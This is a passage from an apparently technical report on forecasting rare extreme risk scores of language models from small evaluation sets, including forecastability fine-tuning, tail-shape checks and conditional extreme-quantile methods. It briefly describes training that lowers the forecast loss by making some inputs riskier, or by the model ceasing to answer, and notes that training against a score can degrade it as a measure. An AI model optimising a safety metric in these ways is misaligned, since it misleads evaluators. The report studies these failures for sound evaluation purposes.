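The size of the evaluation set can change the direction of the error. In a separate test of the smallest Qwen3 model, using a similar score for offensive first words, forecasts were on average 2.5 slope units too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, 0.4 too high with 5,000 and 3.4 too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that several of these scores flatten near an upper limit that the evaluation set doesn't reach, but they could not confirm this in their checks. The result for the eleven models is therefore good evidence that forecasts from 44 prompts can be far too low on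 natural data, but it doesn't establish that they are too low in general.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a more favorable result, but its test probably avoided the problem of missing kinds. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries (the evaluation set) to predict the chance that the remaining 70% (the deployment set) would contain a query above a given level of risk, and the predictions were reliable. The full set consisted of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways. If the wordings were split at random, a particular request had only about a one in 7,500 chance of having no wording in the evaluation set, so nearly every kind of request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set.

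### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

If scores on common inputs contain no information about scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare scores from them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. The shape of the tail of its scores depends on its parameters, so a developer can fine-tune the model until the line predicts its worst scores well.

At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fit the Gumbel-tail line to the evaluation set and compute the loss

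Σ wⱼ·(forecastⱼ − Yⱼ)²,

where Yⱼ is the j-th highest deployment score and forecastⱼ is the line's prediction for it. The sum covers only the scores that require extrapolation, and the weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. An additional penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behavior. New random splits at every step matter because a model trained on one fixed split learns to make the forecast accurate for that split only.

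Minimising this loss can make a model more dangerous. When the forecast is too low, the loss falls whether training lowers the risk of the deployment inputs or raises the risk of the evaluation inputs. In an early experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main safeguard is a mask that blocks any part of the update that would raise a prompt's risk score. Some scores can still rise, because all prompts share the same model parameters and an update that lowers one prompt's score can raise another's.

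In the password game, training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the mask reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. The typical error in probability fell from a factor of nearly 60 to about 1.8. Training the model simply to lower its risk scores, calibrating the forecast, or doing both reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

However, the training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. For practical purposes the trained model no longer leaks at the first token, so forecasting precisely how rarely it does has little value. Much of the gain may also come from the scores moving closer together, which shrinks the errors. On a harder version of the game, training with the mask reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after adjusting for the change in spread the factor was 0.2, meaning the adjusted error was larger than without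 training. Schwarzer and Niekum present the adjustment as a diagnostic and note that other adjustments would give different numbers.

The second main test used the gridworld described earlier. About 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so the 96 evaluation layouts usually included no such layouts and the 1,920 deployment layouts usually included about three. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to maximise the agent's return reduced it by a factor of 15. After calibration, the reduction was a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with ordinary training. Forecastability training also reduced the worst regret to less than a third of its original value.

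### Straightening the tail with less change to the model

A developer may want a better forecast without changing the model so much that its other safety tests become invalid. To that end, Schwarzer and Niekum replaced the mask with a rule that lets a score return towards its original value but penalises any rise above it. They also penalised changes in the spread of the highest scores, so that training would have to straighten the tail instead of compressing it.

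This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. After the adjustment for spread, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of the improvement came from the tail's shape. The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of the 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. The WildChat fit used the top 50 of 250 scores, because with only ten, noise would have left little room for improvement.

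These smaller gains are better evidence for the idea than the 60-fold gain, because the models still had a risk that could be measured and forecast. However, each of the 40 sets of WildChat prompts contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in some cases by a factor of ten. The constraint on raising scores applied only to the training prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum do not count their first twelve runs on WildChat as evidence, although all twelve reduced the forecast error, one of them by a factor of 560. The penalty for changing the model's behavior acted on the wrong token, and the trained models began almost every reply with asterisks. The models they examined gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts. A score based on offensive first words can't distinguish a safer model from one that has stopped answering.

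They also checked the successful password models in ways that training had not used. Five other forecasting methods, including a generalized Pareto fit, improved by factors of 153 to 632 on the harder game. When they checked for leaks later in the reply, neither the model trained for forecastability nor the one trained directly to lower risk revealed the password. By the 3/n rule, 8,064 replies without a leak put an upper limit of about one in 2,700 on the leak rate, but the true limit is weaker because the replies included four samples for each prompt. Sampling at this scale can't confirm reductions of 40 orders of magnitude.

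None of the trained language models had more than eight billion parameters, and most of the tasks were synthetic. Training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs. A developer who already has those scores for the inputs of interest can look at the highest one, so the method is mainly useful for making many later forecasts on similar sets of inputs. More fundamentally, training against a score can make it a worse measure of the harm it stands for. An evaluator who receives a model trained this way should test it with a different score and different prompts.

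### Signs of a bad forecast

An evaluator can look for a bend by plotting the scores against −log(frequency), with enough of the upper tail to show its shape. An upward bend suggests that the forecast will be too low, and a downward bend that it will be too high. Ten points are too noisy to show a moderate bend, so it also helps to refit the line with the top 20, 50 and 100 scores. If the tail is nearly straight, the forecasts should stabilize as scores are added, while a steady drift suggests a curve or a mixture. When Schwarzer and Niekum did this with WildChat, the average error for reply length stayed close to what noise alone would produce. For the average improbability of a reply's tokens, the error grew from 1.1 slope units with ten scores to 6.7 with 500.

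The evaluator should also read the highest-scoring inputs. If eight of the top ten are in Welsh, or use the same trick to get past a refusal, the line mainly describes that one kind of input. Removing the whole cluster and refitting shows how much the cluster affects the forecast. A large change, like the one from 18.2 to 5.5 above, means the forecast depends on how many inputs of that kind happened to be in the evaluation set. The evaluator should then test many more inputs of that kind and make a separate forecast for them.

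None of these checks can detect a kind of input that is missing from the evaluation set. In the password game, the plot for a typical evaluation set could look perfectly straight, with no cluster to remove. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator needs about 940 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one input of a kind that makes up 0.32% of traffic. For rarer kinds, it takes less work to list the ones that users or attackers might plausibly send and test each one.

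## Deriving a conditional quantile from the unconditional tail

Testing more inputs of a suspicious kind works when the evaluator can produce them, for example by writing more prompts in Welsh. It is harder when the condition is a measurement that can take any value. Suppose one classifier rates each request before a chat model answers it, and a second gives the reply a risk score. For requests rated 2, the evaluator wants to know the risk score that only one reply in 10,000 exceeds. Of 10,000 test conversations, perhaps 50 have a rating within 0.04 of 2, which is far too few to fit a tail.

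However, all 10,000 conversations provide evidence about the pooled tail. If the evaluator also knows how ratings and risk scores vary together, they may be able to calculate the conditional quantile from the pooled tail. *Spatial Quantile Predictions for Elliptical Random Fields* (Maume-Deschamps, Rullière and Usseglio-Carleve, 2017) gives a formula for this when the joint distribution is elliptical. *Estimation of conditional extreme risk measures from heavy-tailed elliptical random vectors* (Usseglio-Carleve, 2018) shows how to estimate the formula's parameters from heavy-tailed data.

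### Elliptical distributions

An elliptical distribution is a joint distribution whose density contours are ellipses, or ellipsoids when there are more than two variables. To draw a vector Z from one, choose a direction U uniformly at random, multiply it by a random radius R, stretch and tilt the result with a matrix Λ, and add the centre μ:

Z = μ + R·Λ·U.

The scale matrix Σ = ΛΛᵀ determines the width and tilt of the ellipses, and the radius determines how heavy the tails are. The same radius multiplies every variable, so if it has a heavy tail, all the variables have the same tail index γ.

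The method requires a slightly narrower class, in which each vector is a normal vector multiplied by an independent random size. This class includes the multivariate Student distribution and the normal distribution itself, for which the size is constant.

Let Y be the risk score and X the N variables on which the evaluator conditions. Given X = x, the distribution of Y is still elliptical, with centre μₓ and spread σₓ:

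μₓ = μ_Y + Σ_YX Σ_X⁻¹ (x − μ_X)

σₓ² = Σ_Y − Σ_YX Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_XY.

With one conditioning variable, and both variables standardized to have centre 0 and scale 1, these reduce to μₓ = ρx and σₓ² = 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.6, requests with a rating of 2 have a centre of 1.2 and a spread of 0.8. (The scale is not the standard deviation here. For a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is √3 times the scale.)

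The evaluator can estimate the centre and spread from all the data, but must still find how many spreads above the centre the conditional quantile lies. That number depends on the radius of the conditional distribution, which generally differs from the pooled radius.

### Why the conditional tail is lighter

If a vector has a large size s, the chance that all N conditioning variables fall close to x is proportional to s^(−N), because the range of the vector's possible values grows in proportion to s in each of N directions. A moderate value of X is therefore evidence against a very large size.

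In the pooled data, the share of vectors with size above s falls like s^(−1/γ). Among vectors with X = x, it falls like s^(−1/γ − N). The tail index of Y given X = x is therefore

1/(1/γ + N) = γ/(1 + γN).

The conditional index is smaller than γ, so the conditional tail is lighter than the pooled one. With γ = 1/3, conditioning on one variable reduces the index to 1/4, and conditioning on four reduces it to 1/7. The conditional index doesn't depend on x.

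An evaluator who estimates γ from all the data and uses it for one kind of input will therefore extrapolate too steeply.

### The predictor

The method converts one tail into the other. Measure both distributions in spreads above their centres, and let S be the pooled survival function and Sₓ the conditional one. For large t,

Sₓ(t) ≈ ℓ(x)·S(t^η), with η = 1 + γN.

The exponent η makes the two sides fall at the same rate, since S(t^η) falls like t^(−η/γ) and η/γ = 1/γ + N. The factor ℓ(x) makes them agree in size:

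ℓ(x) = Γ((N + 1 + 1/γ)/2) / [Γ((1 + 1/γ)/2) · π^(N/2) · η · f(x)].

Here Γ is the gamma function and f(x) is the density of the standardized conditioning variables at x. The density is in the denominator, so ℓ(x) is larger for more unusual values of x.

Inverting this relation gives the predictor. If Q(n) is the standardized level that one pooled case in n exceeds, the level that one case in n exceeds when X = x is approximately

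μₓ + σₓ·[Q(n′)]^(1/η), where n′ = ℓ(x)·n + 2(1 − ℓ(x)).

The second term of n′ makes the formula give the correct median and has little effect when n is large. To find a conditional quantile, the evaluator looks up a pooled quantile at a different level and takes a root of it.

Suppose the rating and the risk score jointly follow a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so γ = 1/3. With one conditioning variable, η is 4/3. The density of the standardized rating at x = 2 is 0.0675, which gives ℓ = 8.33. To find the one-in-10,000 level for these requests, the evaluator needs the pooled one-in-83,300 level, which is 45.1. Raising 45.1 to the power 3/4 gives a level for these requests of 17.4 spreads above the centre.

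The Student distribution also has an exact answer, which Usseglio-Carleve uses as a benchmark. With ν degrees of freedom, the conditional quantile is

√((ν + D)/(ν + N)) × the same quantile of a Student distribution with ν + N degrees of freedom,

where D is the squared distance of x from its centre, in standardized units. Here D = 4, so the answer is √(7/4) × 13.03 = 17.2. The predictor is too high by about 1%.

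The table compares the predictor with two other forecasts, which start from the exact 99% conditional quantile and extrapolate with a fixed tail index. All levels are given as the number of spreads above the centre.

| Requests exceeding the level | Exact | Predictor | Extrapolation with the pooled index, 1/3 | Extrapolation with the conditional index, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.96 | 5.43 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
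| 1 in 1,000 | 9.49 | 9.77 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 107 | 49.6 |

The pooled index sets the one-in-10,000 level too high, so only about one request in 31,000 exceeds it. The conditional index is more accurate but gives levels that are too low, because the tail is not yet an exact power law at the 99% quantile. The predictor's error shrinks by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in rarity.

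In the original units, the exact one-in-10,000 level for requests rated 2 is 1.2 + 0.8 × 17.2 = 15.0. The level for all requests pooled is 22.2. Requests rated 2 therefore have a lower extreme quantile than requests in general, even though 2 is an above-average rating and ratings are positively correlated with risk scores. Most of the highest pooled scores come from vectors of very large size, which usually have extreme ratings too. For a rating of 5, the one-in-10,000 level is 30.6.

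For normal distributions the comparison is reversed. The pooled one-in-10,000 level is 3.7, which is lower than the 4.2 for requests rated 2. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether a condition raises or lowers the extreme quantile.

### Estimating the predictor from data

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know γ, η or ℓ(x). Usseglio-Carleve estimates them as follows:

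1. Estimate the centre and scale matrix, and use them to standardize the conditioning variables.
2. Apply the Hill estimator to the k highest values of one standardized variable to get γ̂, and set η̂ = 1 + Nγ̂.
3. Estimate the density f(x) from the share of cases whose squared distance from the centre is close to D.
4. Calculate ℓ̂(x) from γ̂ and the estimated density, and then n′.
5. Extrapolate the pooled tail from the (k + 1)th highest value to the one-in-n′ level, and raise the result to the power 1/η̂.

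With m tests, and W for the (k + 1)th highest value, the estimate is

μₓ + σₓ·[W·(k·n′/m)^γ̂]^(1/η̂).

The outer exponent is 1/η̂ in the published paper and in the slides of Usseglio-Carleve, Maume-Deschamps and Rullière (2018), *Quantile prediction of a random field extending the gaussian setting*. Any copy of the formula that has 1/γ̂ instead is wrong. In the Student example, that exponent would turn 45.1 into about 92,000 instead of 17.4.

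Suppose an evaluator applies these steps to 10,000 test conversations from the Student example and already knows the centre and scale matrix. The paper's preferred settings use the top m^0.6 values, or 251 here. The Hill estimate then averages about 0.38 instead of 0.33, because the tail is not an exact power law that far in. About 107 ratings have a squared distance within 0.16 of 4, which gives the correct density of 0.0675. The estimate of ℓ is about 7.7. The extrapolated pooled level is 55, 22% above the 45.1 that the predictor should use, but the final answer is about 18.4, only 6% above the exact value.

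Most of the error in γ̂ cancels because γ̂ enters the formula twice. When γ̂ is too high, the pooled quantile is too high, but η̂ is also too high, so the evaluator takes a deeper root. Errors in the density also have little effect. With 107 cases near the right distance, the sampling error in ℓ is about 10%, which changes the answer by about 2.5%.

The third step counts every case at the right distance from the centre, in any direction. In the example, ratings near −2 count as well as ratings near 2. With several conditioning variables, this is much easier than finding cases that match x on all of them, but it is valid only if the contours are ellipses.

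The second step relies even more heavily on the assumption. It estimates the tail of the risk score from a conditioning variable, which is possible because all variables in a heavy-tailed elliptical distribution share one tail index. An evaluator could therefore rate a million requests and score far fewer replies. But if the ratings and the risk scores have different tail indices, the extra ratings give a precise estimate of the wrong index. The evaluator should at least estimate γ separately for the two variables and compare the estimates.

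With enough data, the evaluator doesn't need to extrapolate. A million tests would produce about 12 values above the pooled one-in-83,300 level, so the evaluator could read that level from the sorted values and take the root. Observing about 12 values above the conditional one-in-10,000 level would require about 120,000 tests of requests rated exactly 2.

Usseglio-Carleve also uses the conditional index to estimate the average score beyond the quantile. For a heavy tail, this average is roughly the quantile divided by one minus the tail index. With a conditional index of 1/4, the average is about a third higher than the quantile, measured from the centre. With the pooled index of 1/3, it would be about half higher than the quantile.

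### Why linear quantile regression fails here

A more familiar approach is linear quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. It fits a straight line chosen so that a given fraction of scores lies below it. For an elliptical distribution, Usseglio-Carleve and colleagues give the line that the regression approaches as the data grow:

μₓ + σₓ·Q(n).

The slope is correct, but for every x the line lies above the centre by Q(n) times the spread, where Q(n) is the pooled quantile. The regression works for normal distributions because the pooled and conditional quantiles are the same in these units. They differ for heavy tails, and more data doesn't remove the difference.

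In the Student example, the one-in-10,000 line is 22.2 spreads above the centre at every rating. The table shows how often scores actually exceed it.

| Rating | Exact one-in-10,000 level, in spreads above the centre | How often scores exceed the regression line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 1 in 146,000 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 1 in 1,800 |

The line is too high for about 94% of requests and too low for the 6% with ratings furthest from the centre, where it understates the risk. Counting exceedances in the pooled data would not reveal these errors, because exactly one score in 10,000 exceeds the line across all requests.

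A curved regression could in principle follow the true quantile as x changes, but it would still need data near the extreme level. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) notes that direct estimates at such levels are often inaccurate or unstable, and extrapolates from less extreme ones. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) fits a generalized Pareto tail that varies with the conditioning variables. Neither method assumes an elliptical distribution.

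### Simulated data

Usseglio-Carleve tested the estimator on simulated data from a Student distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and two conditioning variables, at a squared distance of 1 from the centre. The correct values are γ = 1/2, η = 2 and ℓ = 3.375. The formula above gives a conditional tail index of 1/4, although the paper's description of the simulation gives 2/5.

At the one-in-100,000 level, the exact conditional quantile is 20.2. Linear quantile regression would approach 223.6, about 11 times the exact value. The predictor gives 20.3 when its parameters have the correct values.

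The table shows the results of estimating the parameters on 1,000 simulated data sets per row. The target level became more extreme as the number of tests grew, and was always beyond the range where the evaluator would expect to see a case.

| Tests in each data set | Level estimated | Standard deviation of the relative error | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
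| 100 | 1 in 316 | 12% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 6% | 86.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 93.8% |

An error of 3% at a level ten times beyond the data is very small for an extreme quantile, and shows how much the elliptical assumption contributes. But the intervals are unreliable in small samples. With 100 tests, the estimates vary 1.8 times as much as the formula for the intervals predicts. That alone would reduce coverage to about 73%, so the estimates must also be biased.

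The choice of k also matters. With 10,000 tests, using the top 1,600 values instead of the top 250 gave very poor estimates of η and ℓ.

The simulation's conditions were favorable. The data came from exactly the family the method assumes, the estimator used the true centre and scale matrix, and x was an ordinary value. The simulation therefore tests the estimation steps but provides no evidence about what happens when the distribution isn't elliptical.

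### Share returns

The paper's one example with real data uses daily returns on five investment funds from January 2007 to December 2016. Usseglio-Carleve aimed to forecast an extreme return on a fund of Japanese shares, given the returns on four others. Those four held American bonds, commodities, shares in smaller European companies and shares in large American companies.

After fitting the model to 2,518 days, the paper forecast the level that the fund's next-day return had a 2.68 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. The estimates were η = 2.62 and ℓ = 6.36, which imply a pooled tail index of about 0.40 and a conditional index of about 0.15. The forecast level was 3.75%, and the actual return was 0.71%.

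Returns should exceed the forecast level only about once in 3,700 days, so checking the forecast against one ordinary day tests almost nothing. A better test in the paper repeats the forecast for every day in the sample. Returns exceeded the forecast level on 4 of the 2,519 days, about six times the average of 0.7 that the model implies, although the paper describes this as a little more than expected. If the model were correct and the days independent, the probability of four or more exceedances would be about 0.5%.

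Usseglio-Carleve points out that decisions by the Bank of Japan caused some of the exceedances. On one of the four days, 4 April 2013, the bank announced a large program of monetary easing. The forecast should still account for such announcements, since they are part of what makes returns extreme. The model may also fail when news affects Japanese shares much more than the other four funds. Such news can produce an extreme return in one variable alone, which the single shared radius makes less likely under the model.

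The evidence for an elliptical distribution was also thin. The histograms of the returns looked symmetrical and the four conditioning funds had similar tail indices, but neither check tested how the returns vary together. The paper treated the days as independent after a brief look at their autocorrelations, though volatile days in financial markets tend to cluster.

The paper sets the level to minimize the large-sample variance of the estimate. At that level, the variance formula gives exactly zero because the two effects of an error in γ̂ cancel. The actual uncertainty isn't zero, since the formula omits smaller sources of error and any error from the statistical model being wrong. An evaluator should choose the level according to the risk that matters, and could estimate the uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data.

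### Many conditioning variables

Adding conditioning variables makes the forecast more specific but the approximation less accurate. For a Student distribution with N conditioning variables, the predictor's relative error shrinks like n^(−2γ/(1 + γN)) as the level becomes more extreme. With γ = 1/3, each tenfold increase in n divides the error by 3.2 for one conditioning variable but by only 1.4 for ten.

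Suppose there are ten conditioning variables and a typical x, with a squared distance of 10. The exact one-in-10,000 level is 5.1 spreads above the centre, but the predictor gives 6.2 even with the correct parameters. Because ℓ is about 1.7 million, the evaluator needs the pooled level that one case in 17 billion exceeds to get the 6.2 figure, and no affordable test set comes close to that level.

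Simulations show the same effect. The preprint of Usseglio-Carleve's paper used three conditioning variables instead of two. With 10,000 tests, only 76 of its 100 confidence intervals contained the true value, and it took 100,000 tests to reach 90. Usseglio-Carleve concludes that the method suits a small number of conditioning variables and values of γ that are neither very large nor very small, and suggests looking for another method when there are many variables.

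### When the tail index is near zero

The estimation theory requires γ to be positive. This is a serious restriction for AI evaluation, because Zhou's log-odds toxicity scores and the rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly had light tails. The papers on the elliptical method apply it to simulated data and share returns, and Usseglio-Carleve's conference abstract also mentions work on temperatures. None applies it to AI outputs.

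Nothing in the estimator's output shows when the tail is too light. Suppose the ratings and risk scores are jointly normal, and the evaluator again has 10,000 tests and wants the one-in-10,000 level for requests rated 2. The correct level is 3.7 spreads above the centre. The Hill estimate, which is always positive, averages about 0.17. The remaining steps then give a level of 5.8, which only about one such request in 360 million would exceed.

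If the evaluator knows that the distribution is normal, the problem is easy because η and ℓ both equal 1, the predictor is exact, and the conditional quantile is μₓ + σₓ times the standard normal quantile. But for some other distributions with γ = 0, η and ℓ don't exist.

The Laplace distribution is one of these. It has exponential tails, and in its multivariate form each vector is a normal vector whose variance is drawn from an exponential distribution. For a standardized score, the pooled tail falls like exp(−√2·t). Conditioning on N variables changes this to t^(−N/2)·exp(−√2·t). If η is 1, the ratio of the conditional tail to the pooled one shrinks to zero because of the extra power of t. The ratio also shrinks to zero if η is smaller than 1, and it grows without limit if η is larger than 1, so no choice of η gives a positive, finite ℓ.

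There is separate work on light-tailed elliptical pairs. Abdous, Fougères and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation of bivariate excess probabilities for elliptical models*, studied how one market's return behaves when another market's return is very high. For standardized variables with correlation ρ, they show that when X exceeds a high level x, Y is approximately normal with

centre ρx and spread √(1 − ρ²)·√(x·ψ(x)).

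The function ψ(x) is the typical amount by which the radius exceeds x when it does. For a normal distribution, ψ(x) = 1/x, so the spread is √(1 − ρ²), as before. If the radius has an exponential tail, ψ is constant and the spread grows like √x. With ρ = 0.6, x = 4 and ψ = 1, the approximate 99% quantile of Y is 2.4 + 0.8 × 2 × 2.33 = 6.1, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution.

To estimate ψ, Abdous and colleagues assume that the radius has a tail like exp(−c·r^β), so that ψ(x) = x^(1−β)/(cβ). They calculate each case's radius from its standardized X and Y and estimate β and c from the largest radii. They also give a correction that adds ρψ(x) to the centre, because the average X among cases with X above x is somewhat higher than x.

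The same normal limit applies when X equals x instead of exceeding it, but it holds for a fixed quantile level as x becomes more extreme. The resulting light-tailed formula therefore doesn't replace the heavy-tailed predictor, which estimates increasingly extreme quantiles at a fixed x. The light-tailed formula could estimate the 99% quantile of the risk score for requests with exceptionally high ratings. It doesn't justify a one-in-a-million forecast for requests with a rating of 2, because the normal approximation may be good in the middle of the conditional distribution and poor in its far tail.

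## Detecting and handling non-elliptical dependence

The elliptical method can fail badly even when the evaluator estimates all its inputs correctly. Suppose each test input gets two independent risk scores, each following a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so their correlation is zero and both have γ = 1/3. The evaluator wants the level that the second score exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000 when the first score equals x. Because the scores are independent, that level is 22.2 for every x.

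A joint Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and zero correlation gives each score the same marginal distribution. But the two scores share one random radius, so they are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Under this model, the level for the second score drops to 11.3 when the first score is 0.

| First score | One-in-10,000 level under the elliptical model | How often the second score really exceeds it |
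|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 0.3 in 10,000 |

The model's level is too low whenever the first score is within 2.9 of zero, as it is for 94% of inputs. The error grows for rarer events. At x = 0, the model's one-in-a-million level is 36, but the second score exceeds 36 about 24 times in a million.

The elliptical method could not detect the problem from its estimates, because the correlation, the tail indices and the pooled quantiles are the same under both distributions. Linear quantile regression would give the right answer here, approaching a flat line at 22.2, although it gives the wrong answer for the joint Student distribution. The normal distribution is the only elliptical distribution in which uncorrelated variables are independent.

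### Why AI scores may not be elliptical

There are several reasons to suspect that scores from AI systems depend on each other in non-elliptical ways. These reasons are hypotheses that an evaluator should test on the system in question.

- **Refusal thresholds.** A chat model may give riskier replies as requests become more dangerous, until it recognises the danger and refuses. Above that point most risk scores drop sharply, while the few requests that get through may have the highest scores of all.
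- **Clusters of attacks.** Role-play prompts, encoded text and long conversations may each produce their own cloud of points. Several ellipses together do not generally make an ellipse.
- **Saturating classifiers.** If a classifier gives bad and very bad replies nearly the same score, the points pile up along a line at the top of its range.
- **Combinations of features.** An agent may leak private data only if it has both read something private and gained the ability to send email. Either feature alone might be almost unrelated to the risk.

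The choice of scale matters too. If two log-odds scores are jointly normal, the corresponding probabilities are not elliptical.

### Four checks and what they miss

The evaluator first standardizes both scores and estimates their correlation. For elliptical data, Abdous and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation as sin(πτ/2), where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, because this is more stable than the usual estimate. Each case then has a radius R, given by

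R² = (X² − 2ρXY + Y²)/(1 − ρ²),

and a direction, which is its angle around the centre after the ellipses have been rescaled to circles.

**Symmetry.** An ellipse is symmetric about its centre, so opposite sides of the cloud should contain similar numbers of points. With the 100 largest radii, an evaluator would detect a true 60–40 split only about half the time. The independent pair passes this check at any sample size because its cloud is perfectly symmetric.

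**Equal tail indices.** In a heavy-tailed elliptical distribution, every weighted sum of the scores has the same γ. The independent pair passes this check too, because its γ is 1/3 in every direction. The check can detect a heavy-tailed score paired with a light-tailed one, but with 100 excesses for each, generalized Pareto fits would show a significant difference between γ = 1/3 and γ = 0 only about half the time.

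**Independence of radius and direction.** This check does show that the independent pair is not elliptical. When one of two independent scores is extreme, the other is usually ordinary, so the points furthest from the centre lie close to the axes. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 tests and takes the 100 points with the largest radii. Under an elliptical distribution, about 50 of them should be closer to a diagonal than to an axis, but for the independent pair only about five are.

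The result is less clear in small samples. With 200 tests, the evaluator might take the ten points with the largest radii and reject the elliptical model if at most one is closer to a diagonal than to an axis. This rule would wrongly reject an elliptical distribution 1% of the time but detect the independent pair only about half the time. Detection is harder with more variables because there are more directions to cover. Five variables have 32 combinations of high and low values, so 100 points with large radii would average about three per combination.

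**Conditional spread.** The evaluator groups cases by x and measures the spread of Y around ρx in each group. For a joint Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the spread should be about three times as large at x = 5 as at x = 0, while for the independent pair it should be the same. With 10,000 tests, about 42 cases have a first score within 0.5 of 5, which is enough to distinguish the two distributions. With 200 tests, the expected number is less than one. The spread mainly describes the middle of each group, so it can miss a rare branch that contains all the failures.

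The evaluator can also test the conditional quantiles directly, at a level within the range of the data. If the elliptical model were right, about 10 of 10,000 cases would exceed their estimated one-in-1,000 levels, but for the independent pair about 29 would. The evaluator should also count exceedances separately for low and high x, because errors in opposite directions could cancel in a combined count.

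Statisticians have also developed formal tests. *Optimal tests for elliptical symmetry* (2019) surveys them and notes that some need bootstrap resampling to set the rejection threshold, and that one has very low power against several alternatives. Another test compares fourth moments, which don't exist for a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. *Conditional tests for elliptical symmetry using robust estimators* (2015) proposes a test that needs no moments, so it is better suited to heavy tails. *Testing for spherical and elliptical symmetry* (2020) simulated a bootstrap test on samples of 100 and 200 and found that its power compared well with that of earlier tests. *Elliptical Symmetry Tests in R* (2020) describes a package that implements several existing tests, and *A KL-divergence based test for elliptical distribution* (2025) proposes a newer one.

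Passing such a test is weak evidence about the tail, because most of the data come from the middle of the distribution. With a large sample, the test may also reject ellipticity because of a small irregularity near the centre that has no effect on extreme quantiles. The check on the largest radii is more relevant to a tail forecast.

If the elliptical model fails and x is an ordinary value, the evaluator can model the tail of the score directly as a function of x. If x is extreme, the right method depends on the tail dependence between x and the score.

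### Tail dependence

The usual measure of tail dependence is χ, which Rohrbeck and Tawn (2022), in *Some benefits of standardisation for conditional extremes*, define as the limit of

P(Y is above its p-quantile | X is above its p-quantile)

as p approaches 1. If χ is positive, the variables can reach their most extreme values together, and statisticians call them asymptotically dependent. If χ is zero, they are asymptotically independent, though they may still be strongly related at every level an evaluator can observe.

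Two normal variables have χ = 0 for any correlation below 1. For a joint Student distribution with ν degrees of freedom,

χ = 2·P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T follows a Student distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, χ is about 0.25. The table compares the two distributions at finite levels, with a correlation of 0.5 in both.

| Level of both variables | Normal: chance that Y exceeds it if X does | Student, ν = 4 |
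|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 25% |

The chances differ by a factor of about two at the one-in-100 level and more than 50 at the one-in-a-million level. In 10,000 tests, about 100 cases would fall above the first level and almost certainly none above the second. The evaluator could use these data to check whether the chance falls as the level rises, but not whether it eventually reaches zero.

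The formula also explains the counterexample. With ν = 3 and ρ = 0, χ is 0.12, so under the elliptical model, when one score is extreme, the other is also extreme about 12% of the time. For independent scores, χ is zero.

Rohrbeck and Tawn point out that many models of joint extremes allow only one kind of behavior. Some require χ to be positive unless the variables are completely independent. Such a model, applied to the normal distribution in the table, would keep the chance of a joint extreme roughly constant as the level rises, and increasingly overestimate it.

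### The Heffernan–Tawn model

Heffernan and Tawn (2004), in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, proposed a model that covers both cases. It describes how Y behaves when X is extreme, without requiring Y to be extreme as well. In its current form, it has six steps:

1. Put X and Y on a common scale. If a share S of cases exceeds a value above the median, replace the value with −ln(2S). Values below the median get the mirror-image formula, which gives each variable a standard Laplace distribution.
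2. Choose a high threshold for X and keep only the pairs above it.
3. Fit Y = aX + X^b·Z, where Z is a random residual that doesn't depend on X. Here a lies between −1 and 1, and b is below 1.
4. Calculate the residual Z = (Y − aX)/X^b for each pair and keep the whole set.
5. Simulate new pairs by drawing X above the level of interest, drawing one of the residuals at random and calculating Y.
6. Convert the simulated values back to the original scales.

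To estimate a and b in the third step, Heffernan and Tawn temporarily treat Z as normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Y then has mean aX + μX^b and standard deviation σX^b, and they estimate all four parameters by maximum likelihood. The simulation uses the actual residuals, so the normal assumption affects only the estimates of a and b.

Both conversions need a complete distribution for each variable. Heffernan and Tawn fit a generalized Pareto tail above a threshold and use the observed frequencies below it. Extreme values of X and Y on the original scales are therefore only as accurate as those two tail fits.

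If a = 1 and b = 0, Y rises at the same rate as X and the variables are asymptotically dependent. If a is between 0 and 1, Y tends to rise more slowly than X. For normal variables with a positive correlation ρ, the theoretical limits are a = ρ² and b = 1/2. Independent variables have a = b = 0, so the model draws Y from its ordinary distribution. In the counterexample, it would give the correct one-in-10,000 level of 22.2 for any extreme x.

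### A cheap monitor and an expensive harm rating

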